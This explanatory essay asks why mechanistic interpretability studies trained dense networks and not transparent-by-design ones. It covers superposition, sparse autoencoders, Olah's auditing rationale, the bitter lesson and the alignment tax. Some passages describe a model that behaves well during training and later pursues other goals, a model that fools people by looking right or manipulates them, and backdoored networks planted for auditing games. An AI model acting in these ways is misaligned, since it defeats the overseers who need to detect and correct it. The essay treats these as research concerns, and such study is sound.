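# Why mechanistic interpretability studies trained dense networks instead of designing transparent ones

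## What is being chosen, and what would the alternative be?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs by examining the numbers inside them. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Such networks underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many people came to the field out of concern for safety, hoping that understanding a system's internal workings will expose faults or deception that tests of its behaviour miss. Most of them study networks that a developer has already trained to perform as well as possible. A smaller group tries to build networks whose workings people can follow from the start. Researchers disagree about which is the better use of a safety researcher's time, and part of the dispute concerns how networks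 come to exist.

### How a network gets its abilities

Developers train a language model rather than writing its abilities into it. They choose an architecture (the layout of the arithmetic), a body of text and an objective, usually to predict the next word. The model's adjustable numbers start out random. After each prediction, a separate algorithm changes them to make the correct word slightly more likely, and it repeats this trillions of times. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the result to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without any idea how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) states that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

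A typical layer of a network takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of *weights* W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple function to the result. One common function, called ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. With ReLU, the layer computes h = ReLU(Wx + b). Each entry of h is a *neuron*, and its value on a given input is its *activation*. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input. If a layer has d neurons, its activations on one input form a point in a d-dimensional space called activation space. Language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which layers like this one alternate with *attention heads*, which carry information from one word of a text to another.

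Anyone with a copy of the model can read and change all of these numbers. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. But a complete list of the weights would not, by itself, explain the model or help anyone predict what it will do with a new prompt.

In an ordinary, or *dense*, network, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron depends at least slightly on almost every neuron in the layer below. In a *weight-sparse* network, the training procedure forces almost all weights to be exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 are also called sparse, which can mislead. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each word through only a few of them. Most of the network is unused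 at any moment, but almost all its weights are nonzero, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues class it as dense.

### Features, circuits and superposition

The obvious first step in interpreting a dense network is to find out what each neuron responds to. This sometimes works. For example, Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, has neurons that respond to curves and little else. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and neurons with one clear meaning appear to be rare in language models.

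They therefore turned from the neuron to the *feature*: a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in activation space. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal condition: if a direction represents refusal, pushing the activations along it should make the model refuse more. The field has no agreed definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as properties that humans understand, but hesitated because a protein-folding network might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist would at first recognise.

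Features matter because the network computes with them. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. The standard example involves two attention heads. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again some pages later. One head attaches to each word a record of the word before it. The other head uses these records to find the word that followed "Ada" earlier, which is "Lovelace", and raises its probability as the next word. The same circuit completes any repeated sequence of words.

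Why, then, do neurons respond to unrelated things? The leading explanation is *superposition*, the storing of more features than a layer has neurons, by letting the features overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to keep track of red, green and blue. With one neuron per colour, one colour would go unrecorded. The layer can instead give each colour its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

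- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The layer records several colours at once by adding their vectors. A later layer measures how much red is present by taking the dot product of the stored point with the red vector, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. A pure red gives a red reading of 1, but it also gives green and blue readings of cos 120° = −0.5, although neither colour is present. These false readings are called *interference*. ReLU then sets both to zero, so the network recovers the original exactly.

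| Colours present | Stored point | Raw readings (red, green, blue) | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two colours are present, their readings come out at half strength. When all three are present, the vectors cancel and the layer stores nothing. The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each colour independently appears in one input out of a hundred, two or more coincide in about three inputs out of ten thousand, so the layer gains a third feature with almost no interference. If each appears half the time, two or more coincide in half of all inputs.

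Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn to make this trade in training. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, arranged in opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, overlap never improved the results. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so each pair can interfere much less than the three colours do.

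It is less certain that large language models work this way. Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still call superposition in these models a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who helped to pioneer the study of single neurons, has raised a more radical doubt. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he argues that researchers have misread such neurons. One famous neuron in Inception v1 responds to both cars and cats, and Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape common to the two. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top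 models. One reinterpreted neuron in an old image network is weak evidence about a language model. But if Cammarata is right in general, dense networks are more readable than people feared and there is less need to replace them. If superposition is the cause, the networks are opaque because their architecture permits it, and a designer could try to build one that doesn't.

### Reverse engineering a finished network

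*Reverse engineering* studies a trained network as it is. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: decompose the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the descriptions are correct.

The best-known tool for the decomposition is the *sparse autoencoder*, which is meant to undo superposition. Researchers record a model's activations h on a large amount of text and train a second network to reconstruct them. Its first half turns h into a much longer list z, and its second half builds an approximation ĥ by adding up directions from a learned dictionary, each multiplied by its entry in z. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which drives most of them to zero. Each activation is then approximated by a sum of a few directions out of thousands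 or millions, and researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature. In the colour example, a successful autoencoder would take a point in the plane and return three numbers, at least one of them zero.

Researchers describe a part by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and at what it changes further on in the network. This is easy to get wrong. Sharkey and colleagues recount an experiment in which people labelled directions inside BERT, an early Google language model, and gave the same direction quite different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

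Explanations of a trained network therefore need to be validated. One common test copies activations between two runs of the model. Researchers record a component's activations on "the capital of Italy is", insert them while the model processes "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. A harder test is to rebuild part of the network by hand from the explanation and check that the network still works, as Cammarata and colleagues did in 2020 with a curve detector. These tests measure *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Sparse autoencoders have had trouble producing faithful explanations. When OpenAI researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-entry dictionary, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, because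 the dictionary had left out information that GPT-4 was using.

For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to give a full account of a network by this method. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has moved towards work that could help safety now or within 18 months. This is a large change of aim, but the team still studies models that Anthropic trained for other purposes.

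### Building for transparency

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability research into three threads, which roughly follow the field's history. The oldest aims to build models that are interpretable by design. When large neural networks became dominant, researchers in a second thread tried to explain why a model made a particular decision, and they developed methods that score how much each pixel or word contributed to an output. The third and most recent thread is mechanistic interpretability, which reverse engineers a model to explain how it solves a whole class of problems.

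Both of the later threads are *post-hoc*, meaning that the analysis starts after someone has trained the model for performance alone. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) uses the term only for outside tools that explain a finished model and puts mechanistic work in a separate category. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, apply it to both. Their wider sense fits better here because the question is when researchers should step in.

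The classic models that are *transparent by design* are small. A decision tree for loans asks a series of yes-or-no questions about income and missed payments, and may fit on a page. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A generalised additive model, which is a little more flexible, computes F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where each f is a curve that anyone can plot and inspect. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has long urged people to use models like these for high-stakes decisions. They suit tables in which every column already has a meaning, but language does not come in that form, and Gao, Meng and colleagues judge such models too limited for complex language tasks.

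Neural networks can be designed to be partly transparent. A *concept bottleneck* model must base its output on a list of concepts that people chose beforehand. A network that grades X-rays, for instance, might first score the narrowing of a joint and the presence of bone spurs, then compute the grade from those scores alone. A doctor can check the scores and correct them. However, the model loses accuracy if the list omits something that matters. Barez and colleagues contrast this approach with structural constraints, which restrict a network's wiring but let it learn its own features. They think structural constraints may be more useful for safety, where the concern is often a failure that nobody thought to list.

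Several groups have modified the transformer itself along these lines. Backpack language models store a few fixed vectors for each word, one per sense, and compute their output as a weighted sum of these vectors, so an editor can alter one sense of a word directly. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace single weights with learned curves that a person can inspect. Some mixture-of-experts designs use hundreds of thousands of tiny experts in the hope that each will do one recognisable job, and the weight-sparse transformer cuts most of the connections. These designs all meet the criterion of Gao, Meng and colleagues that the readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one changes the output. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a separate network that approximates the model from outside. According to the same survey, researchers have tested most of these designs only at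 small or moderate scale.

Even people who reverse-engineer trained networks see the appeal of designing transparent ones. Sharkey and colleagues call training for performance and interpreting afterwards "the current strategy", and concede that it may not be the best way to get a model that is both capable and interpretable. Those who keep to this strategy usually give three reasons.

One reason to study trained dense networks is that transparent ones may not be able to compete with them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, states that concept bottlenecks and weight-sparse transformers typically do worse than opaque models on large, complex tasks, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues write that their own sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". On this view, developers would keep deploying opaque models, and safety would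 depend on understanding those models.

Another is that a few companies decide how to build frontier models, the most capable of their day, and most interpretability researchers have little influence over those decisions. They can study the models those companies release or give them access to, whether or not anyone adopts a new architecture.

The remaining reason to study trained networks is scientific discovery. Some networks do things that no person can, such as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. Sharkey and colleagues infer that a system that outperforms every human-designed tool in a science must represent something about the world that people do not yet know, and scientists might learn it by interpreting the network.

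## What did the field's founders hope to gain from networks as they are?

Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", already had all three reasons in mind. He worked at Google Brain, led OpenAI's interpretability team, and then helped start Anthropic. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), he says he was drawn to the subject because nobody knows how to write a program that recognises what is in a photograph, yet people can train a network to do it. If somebody had found such a program on the internet in 2012, he says, everyone would have rushed to reverse engineer it.

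### From DeepDream to circuits

The work began in 2015, when Olah and others at Google altered images step by step to excite parts of an image-recognition network, and released the psychedelic results as DeepDream. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) present their later research as a continuation of that project. The later research mainly used *feature visualisation*, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that one chosen neuron fires more strongly. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it excited the neuron. A collection of photographs that make the neuron fire is weaker evidence of what it detects, because a neuron that fires at pictures of dogs might be responding to the grass.

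Several of Olah's earlier approaches failed, including compressing a network's activations into a few dimensions. Describing how the layers bend the space of the data worked only for trivial networks. He settled on a method he calls "almost stupidly simple", which is to find out what each neuron does and then read the weights between neurons. He compares neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions, which make sense only to someone who knows what the variables stand for.

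The essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the method and opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles about Inception v1 in the online journal Distill. Olah had helped to found Distill because academic machine learning mostly rewarded record benchmark scores. Inception v1 has around 10,000 distinct neurons, described in Distill as few enough for a group to go through one by one.

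In the essay, Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and that people can understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, *universality*, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Universality matters to anyone deciding whether to study networks that other people have trained, because if it holds, understanding a circuit in one model helps researchers understand the next. Olah and colleagues conceded that if it is mostly false, they would have to pick a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Their evidence for universality was anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and one other simple kind of feature in four well-known vision networks.

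The curve detectors were also the founders' best example of a circuit they understood in detail. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) retrace the work in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters (weights and constants) spread over five layers. Its early neurons detect edges, later ones assemble these into lines, and the last ones assemble lines into curves. The neurons might have memorised certain curved objects, so the team tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. The team then rebuilt the circuit by hand, and the rebuilt version responded to the same images in much the same way as the original.

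Kästner and Crook observe that Olah's team approached the network much as biologists approach an organism. Biologists study organisms as they find them, and the comparison probably helped make it seem natural to do the same with networks.

### What the name covers

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to separate this work from saliency maps, the pixel-scoring methods then usually used to explain image classifiers. Anthropic researchers gave the first explicit definition in 2021: "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers". Under that definition, the field studies trained networks partly because its name refers to that work. Researchers who design transparent networks tend to use other names, such as "intrinsic interpretability", the term used by Gao, Meng and colleagues.

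The term has since become looser. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four senses, the widest of which covers all research on interpreting AI. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field by its search for explanations that are causal, falsifiable and about the model itself. A network built to be readable could have such explanations too. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues arguably combined designing for readability with mechanistic interpretability when they trained weight-sparse transformers and then looked for circuits in them.

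Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many newcomers came from outside machine learning, worried that language models posed an existential risk, and that charities in the effective altruism movement gave millions of dollars to mechanistic research. Some of those people and grants could have gone to transparent architectures instead.

### Auditing before deployment

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger gave an early, detailed account of why safety researchers should want this work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Olah called it "a pretty accurate description" of his views and credited many of the ideas to the circle around Distill. Hubinger lists four benefits in Olah's order of importance: auditing, deliberate design, feedback on process, and using AI as a microscope instead of an agent.

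Auditing lets developers examine what a model has learned before they deploy it, and discard it and try again if it has picked up a dangerous goal. Olah calls this a mulligan, golf slang for a free second shot. To measure their progress, Olah's team played an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger adds the condition that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the tools.

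Two years later, Olah set out the reasoning more fully in *Interpretability* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a funder that was inviting research proposals. He first distinguishes known safety problems from unknown ones. Developers can foresee a known problem or see it in the model's behaviour, so tests will catch it and human feedback can probably correct it. An unknown problem is one that nobody thinks to test for. Even a problem that developers foresee may appear only in situations that training did not cover. In the extreme case, a model understands that it is in training and behaves well until training ends, so watching its behaviour during training would not reveal that it will later pursue different goals.

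Software engineers catch many unforeseen faults by reading the code. Nobody can read a network this way by default, but Olah regards its parameters as something like a compiled program, a long list of machine instructions. If researchers could translate the parameters into algorithms that people understand, auditors could look for faults that no one had predicted.

Olah's evidence came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Researchers found neurons in it for race, religion, pregnancy, mental health and physical disability, among other traits. One neuron for Asian culture made the caption "I feel pressured" more likely. Bias research had focused on race and gender, so ordinary tests could easily have missed the other traits. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah adds that about 5 percent of CLIP's last layer dealt with geography, which he "would not have guessed in a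 hundred years". He therefore asked applicants for methods that do not assume what a network computes.

Superposition makes auditing harder. An auditor can report a bias if a neuron for "female" excites one for "nurse" and inhibits one for "doctor". Olah points out that it is much less clear what to conclude when a neuron for "wheel/female/tree" excites one for "car/nurse/waterfall".

Olah also wanted methods that work on "standard, widely used neural networks". He does not explain why, but the comparison with code supplies a reason. Reviewing one program tells an engineer little about the faults in another program that does the same job. Likewise, a transparent model might learn the same task as an opaque one without acquiring its hidden fault, so an auditor has to examine the model the developer will deploy.

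The auditing argument does not rule out transparent models. If developers deployed them, auditors could read them, presumably with less effort. Olah accepted that a model engineered to be interpretable was "fair game", provided it was "equally performant and easy to train". He also asked whether sparser weights would make networks less polysemantic, four years before OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. The argument therefore favours reverse engineering only if transparent models cannot match dense networks in performance and ease of training, or if developers decline to use them for some other reason.

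Reverse engineering could also be useful if it only partly succeeded. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah describes a series of fallbacks. At best, people would understand everything in a powerful model. Failing that, they might understand one part, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it was manipulating someone. Failing that, they might catch some problems some of the time, or at least learn how common such problems are. Olah thought developers would find it easier to coordinate around concrete examples of unsafe systems than around an abstract danger. Anthropic's team has since shifted somewhat toward these less ambitious goals.

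### Design after understanding

Deliberate design came second on Olah's list. Researchers mostly improve models by trying many changes and keeping whatever raises the score. Olah hoped they would instead learn why a model worked and use that knowledge to build a better one, whose failures they could also foresee. He compared them to builders who have only ever seen bridges made by piling up wood. Such builders might not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they had seen someone analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice when nobody had done so.

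The founders expected design to grow out of reverse engineering. The kind of design they had in mind differed from a decision tree or a concept bottleneck, because someone can know why an architecture performs well and still be unable to read what it has learned. Olah and colleagues came closer to transparency by design when they discussed polysemantic neurons. They hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into a larger one without such neurons, or to train networks that never develop them.

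Olah explained the obstacle in a comment on Hubinger's post. "Principled model design", he wrote, was far less effective than existing methods and *neural architecture search*, in which a program automatically tries many layouts. In Inception v1, for example, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, so adding neurons there might improve how a model handles curvature. Olah's team had thought hard to arrive at this modest suggestion. Meanwhile, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

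This is only an anecdote about vision models in 2019, but it comes from someone who wanted deliberate design to succeed. In 2021, Olah still knew of no compelling case where understanding a network had helped anyone improve one.

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that knowing what a particular trained model does is good for safety, while knowing why an architecture works well mostly makes AI more capable. Olah answered that many people expect the first kind of knowledge to lead to the second. He had asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and nearly all wanted to learn from it how to improve their models.

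If understanding networks helped people design better ones, it would also speed up AI. Hubinger reports that Olah accepted this risk because he thought the harm and the benefit would arrive together. If design based on understanding beat automated search, AI would advance faster, but its builders would know more about what they were building. Otherwise, interpretability would lose that benefit but still be useful for auditing.

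Olah also thought that studying existing networks would suit people who could not train large ones. Few laboratories could afford to build the biggest models, but researchers elsewhere could still do relevant work by interpreting them. He hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to trace circuits they had not designed.

### Feedback and microscopes

The third benefit was feedback on process. Developers usually train a model on the quality of its outputs. With good interpretability tools, they could also reward it for reaching an output in an acceptable way, as teachers ask students to show their work. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of a bias too subtle for a person to notice by judging the outputs. It also warns that a model might learn to fool people by looking right in the interface. A model rewarded for transparency would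 also no longer be a network trained for performance alone, so this plan too went beyond networks as they are.

The final proposal was *microscope AI*, a term Cammarata coined. Many people in AI safety had accepted that developers would build agents, systems that act in the world. Olah suggested training a network only to predict data, reading what it had learned, and leaving the decisions to people. Hubinger's example is Google Translate, which people normally use for its translations. People using it as a microscope would instead extract the knowledge of language stored inside it. Byrnes thought such a model would be safer because it need not consider the effects of its outputs, and so would have no reason to manipulate anyone.

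Olah agreed that microscopes would probably lose out to agents, and was mostly counting on the other three benefits. Learning what networks have discovered is now a standard reason for studying them, but Olah originally expected it least of the four benefits.

### Turning a network back into code

All of this assumed that people could understand a large network. Hubinger names that belief as one of the biggest differences between Olah and others in AI safety. Olah imagined a kind of reverse compilation that would turn a network's weights into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the model and people could understand it. He conjectured that a model's concepts would become clearer as it approached human ability and more alien once it passed that level.

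Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked whether "faithful" meant that the code would give exactly the same output as the network for every input, or only that it would capture the important parts. Exact equality looked impossible to Dai, because networks work with continuous quantities and ordinary code is discrete. Dai could not see how the looser version would work either, and proposed trying it on a toy network of 100 neurons.

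Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, replied without claiming to speak for Olah. Goh wrote that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and that rounding errors alone rule out a perfect match. As a working definition, Goh suggested that the interpretable version should be able to replace the original "with no impact on final accuracy". Researchers could round weights and delete any that made no difference to accuracy, but they were not trying to build approximations. Goh also thought that people could understand numerical procedures as well as discrete ones, and said that the team was already testing the idea on a fairly sophisticated vision model.

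The dictionary that OpenAI later built for GPT-4 falls far short of Goh's standard, but even that standard may be too lenient for auditing. It relies on accuracy, which is an average over many examples. A weight that matters only in one rare situation barely affects the average, so the standard might let researchers delete it, even though it could be what an auditor is looking for. For example, a network that labels pictures of a dog and a cat together as a rifle would score almost normally on a test set with few such pictures.

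By 2021 Olah had proposed stricter tests of full understanding. Researchers might explain every neuron in terms of the neurons in the layer before it, like a proof by induction. They might account for every weight, explaining, for example, that a wheel detector should excite a car detector only from the bottom of the image because that is where cars have wheels. Or they might rebuild the whole network by hand without consulting the original. The curve circuits had roughly met all of these tests, but researchers had reverse engineered only about 30 percent of the neurons in Inception v1.

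Language models of the time had hundreds of billions of parameters, millions of times more than the curve circuit. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah says this problem of scale scares him most, but he offers some answers. Many curve neurons are rotated copies of one another, which simplifies that circuit about fiftyfold, and other circuits might have similar regularities. Researchers might also find larger structures in a network and study closely only those that matter for safety. If the stakes were high enough, society could pay a thousand people to audit networks.

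Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, did not expect inspection by hand to scale. He also doubted that clear concepts would be easy to find, because neuroscientists struggle to recover people's concepts from the wiring of the brain, even though other people readily understand those concepts. Olah put his confidence at perhaps a little over 50 percent and admitted that he was "probably slightly delusionally optimistic".

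## Why expect a transparent model to lose to an opaque one?

Many researchers doubt that anyone can meet Olah's condition for transparent models, which was that they perform as well as ordinary ones and train as easily. Their argument has four premises:

1. In the long run, general methods that use more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge.
2. A readable structure is either built-in human knowledge or a constraint on what the network can learn. A transparent model will therefore be less capable than an opaque one that cost as much to train.
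3. Developers deploy the model that performs best.
4. Safety work on a weaker model does not protect anyone from a stronger one.

If all four are true, safety researchers should work on the opaque models that developers will deploy. But someone could accept that transparent models will be weaker and still deny that developers have to deploy the strongest model they can build.

### The bitter lesson

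The premise about computation comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton sees the same pattern repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build what they know about a subject into a program. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough comes from people who instead put far more computation into search or learning.

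Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. If the available computing power were fixed, adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. Computing power looks fixed over a typical research project, but over a slightly longer period much more becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better than those that can't.

He gives four examples:

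- **Chess.** Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to exploit human understanding of the game, and some complained that people do not play by brute force.
- **Go.** The same thing happened 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
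- **Speech recognition.** In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, a US defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them. Deep learning later won with even less human knowledge.
- **Vision.** Early programs searched images for edges or simple solid shapes. Modern networks learn what to look for.

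Olah's team later found that Inception v1 had learned edge detectors in its early layers. The vision engineers had been right that edges are useful for seeing but, on Sutton's account, wrong to think that people had to supply the detectors.

Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He writes that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, because these are part of an endlessly complex outside world. Instead, they should build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself. If he is right, a designer who lists in advance the concepts a model may use, as in a concept bottleneck, will always leave something out.

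Taken literally, this is a problem for reverse engineers too. If the contents of a capable network are irredeemably complex, people may be unable to understand them even after training. Reverse engineers have an advantage over designers because they only have to recognise what a network has learned, rather than think of it first. But nothing in Sutton's essay suggests that recognising it will be easy.

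The history also supports Sutton less clearly than he suggests. In notes on the essay, the science writer Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. For example, if a pawn blocked a rook's path but might capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the credit it would get for a clear path. Deep Blue's builders considered this rule critically important in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess from the rules alone, which supports Sutton. But Nielsen guesses that in 1997 Deep Blue would have easily beaten a program built that way.

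Nielsen mainly objects to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim that general methods are ultimately the most effective, because it could mean in five years or in a hundred. A safety researcher needs to know which, since a transparent model would only have to keep up with opaque ones while people are deciding how far to trust powerful AI.

In language modeling, however, generic networks trained on vast amounts of text replaced systems built on linguistic rules some time ago. Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the bitter lesson applies most where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. In some areas of physics, building in known symmetries makes otherwise hopeless problems solvable. Nobody has comparable equations for language, so the bitter lesson probably applies most strongly to language models, the models that worry safety researchers most.

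### Is readable structure a kind of built-in knowledge?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people designed the convolutional network, one of deep learning's great successes, to apply the same small detectors at every position in an image, because an object can appear anywhere in the frame. A network that had to learn this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation to train.

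Brooks thought image networks needed more built-in structure. One network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this error, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's colour in different lighting. Engineers could try to fix this with a much larger training set, but someone would have to create and label it. Brooks called this "sleight of hand", since it only moves the human effort somewhere else. He wanted researchers to compare everything each solution requires, including human ingenuity and electricity.

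Sutton had already acknowledged in his essay that modern vision networks use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". He and Brooks agree that successful networks contain some human design, but disagree about whether adding more would help.

People designed transformers too, and companies still adjust their architecture. The newsletter Latent Space describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", which suggests that it runs data through some layers more than once. An economist writing for Econlib in early 2026 concludes that scaling works, but its efficiency depends on human insight, which people once used to encode intelligence directly and now use to shape and steer systems that learn.

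It therefore matters what kind of structure a transparent design imposes. A concept bottleneck's list is exactly the kind of content that Sutton warned against. A sparsity constraint contains no concepts at all, so Sutton's case against built-in content does not apply to it. (Goodfire likewise claims to respect the bitter lesson in its attempts to guide training.)

But a constraint can hurt performance even if it encodes no knowledge about the task. Sutton warns that methods based on human knowledge tend to become complicated in ways that make them less able to take advantage of computation. A constraint chosen for human convenience might have the same effect. A commenter on Brooks's post suggests that a good constraint rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones.

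Convolution is a form of sparsity, because each neuron connects only to a small patch of the image. It suits photographs because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. Nobody has shown that weight sparsity suits the structure of language equally well. Researchers impose it to make networks easier for people to understand, and it may exclude good solutions that need many small weights.

Superposition gives a more specific reason to expect a transparent model to lose. If large language models store many more features than they have neurons, as in the colour example, giving each feature its own neuron would require a much larger network. This reasoning doesn't depend on Sutton's history. If superposition is what makes networks opaque, they are opaque partly because they use their neurons efficiently. If Cammarata is right that researchers have exaggerated superposition, a transparent network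 would need fewer extra neurons.

Despite its drawbacks, weight sparsity can make circuits smaller. When Gao, Rajaram and colleagues compared sparse and dense models that predicted text about equally well, the circuits they found for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models.

### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers call this sort of cost an *alignment tax*. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines it as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned rather than unaligned, where "aligned" roughly means that the system tries to do what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2017 that aligning an AI would add significantly to its development time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano built the idea into a wider account of AI safety in a 2019 talk, *Current work in AI alignment*. Commenting on Christiano's post about the talk, *AI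 alignment landscape* (2019), Rohin Shah describes the tax as the extra technical cost of safety, and notes that Christiano applies it to whether a system is trying to do the right thing, not to whether it is competent.

The alignment tax may be extra money, extra time or lost performance. markovial and Dakara expect it to fall between two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. The maximum tax removes all of a system's performance, so people must choose between an unaligned system and none.

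A transparent model can still be misaligned, since a developer might understand it perfectly and discover that it has terrible goals. But if developers need a transparent model in order to check its goals, any performance they give up for transparency becomes part of the alignment tax. Much of the appeal of reverse engineering is that it leaves the model's performance alone, so a developer pays only for the research. That advantage matters little if the research fails to find what matters.

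Christiano distinguishes two ways to deal with the tax. People can get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. Or they can reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easiest to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. Designing a cheaper transparent architecture is an attempt to reduce it.

### How far behind would a transparent model be?

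OpenAI's weight-sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of equal ability. Converting that penalty into years helps show what it means in a race.

According to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, the amount of calculation used to train frontier language models, called *training compute*, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose that a transparent model needs P times as much compute as an equally capable opaque one, and that frontier compute grows by a factor of g each year. A transparent model trained with as much compute as today's frontier models will then match the frontier opaque models of t years earlier, where gᵗ = P, so t = ln P / ln g. If P is 100 and growth is fivefold, t = 4.61 / 1.61, or about 2.9 years. If P is 1,000, t is about 4.3 years.

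| Yearly growth in frontier training compute | Lag with a 100-fold penalty | Lag with a 1,000-fold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 5× (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 4× | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 2.5× | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |

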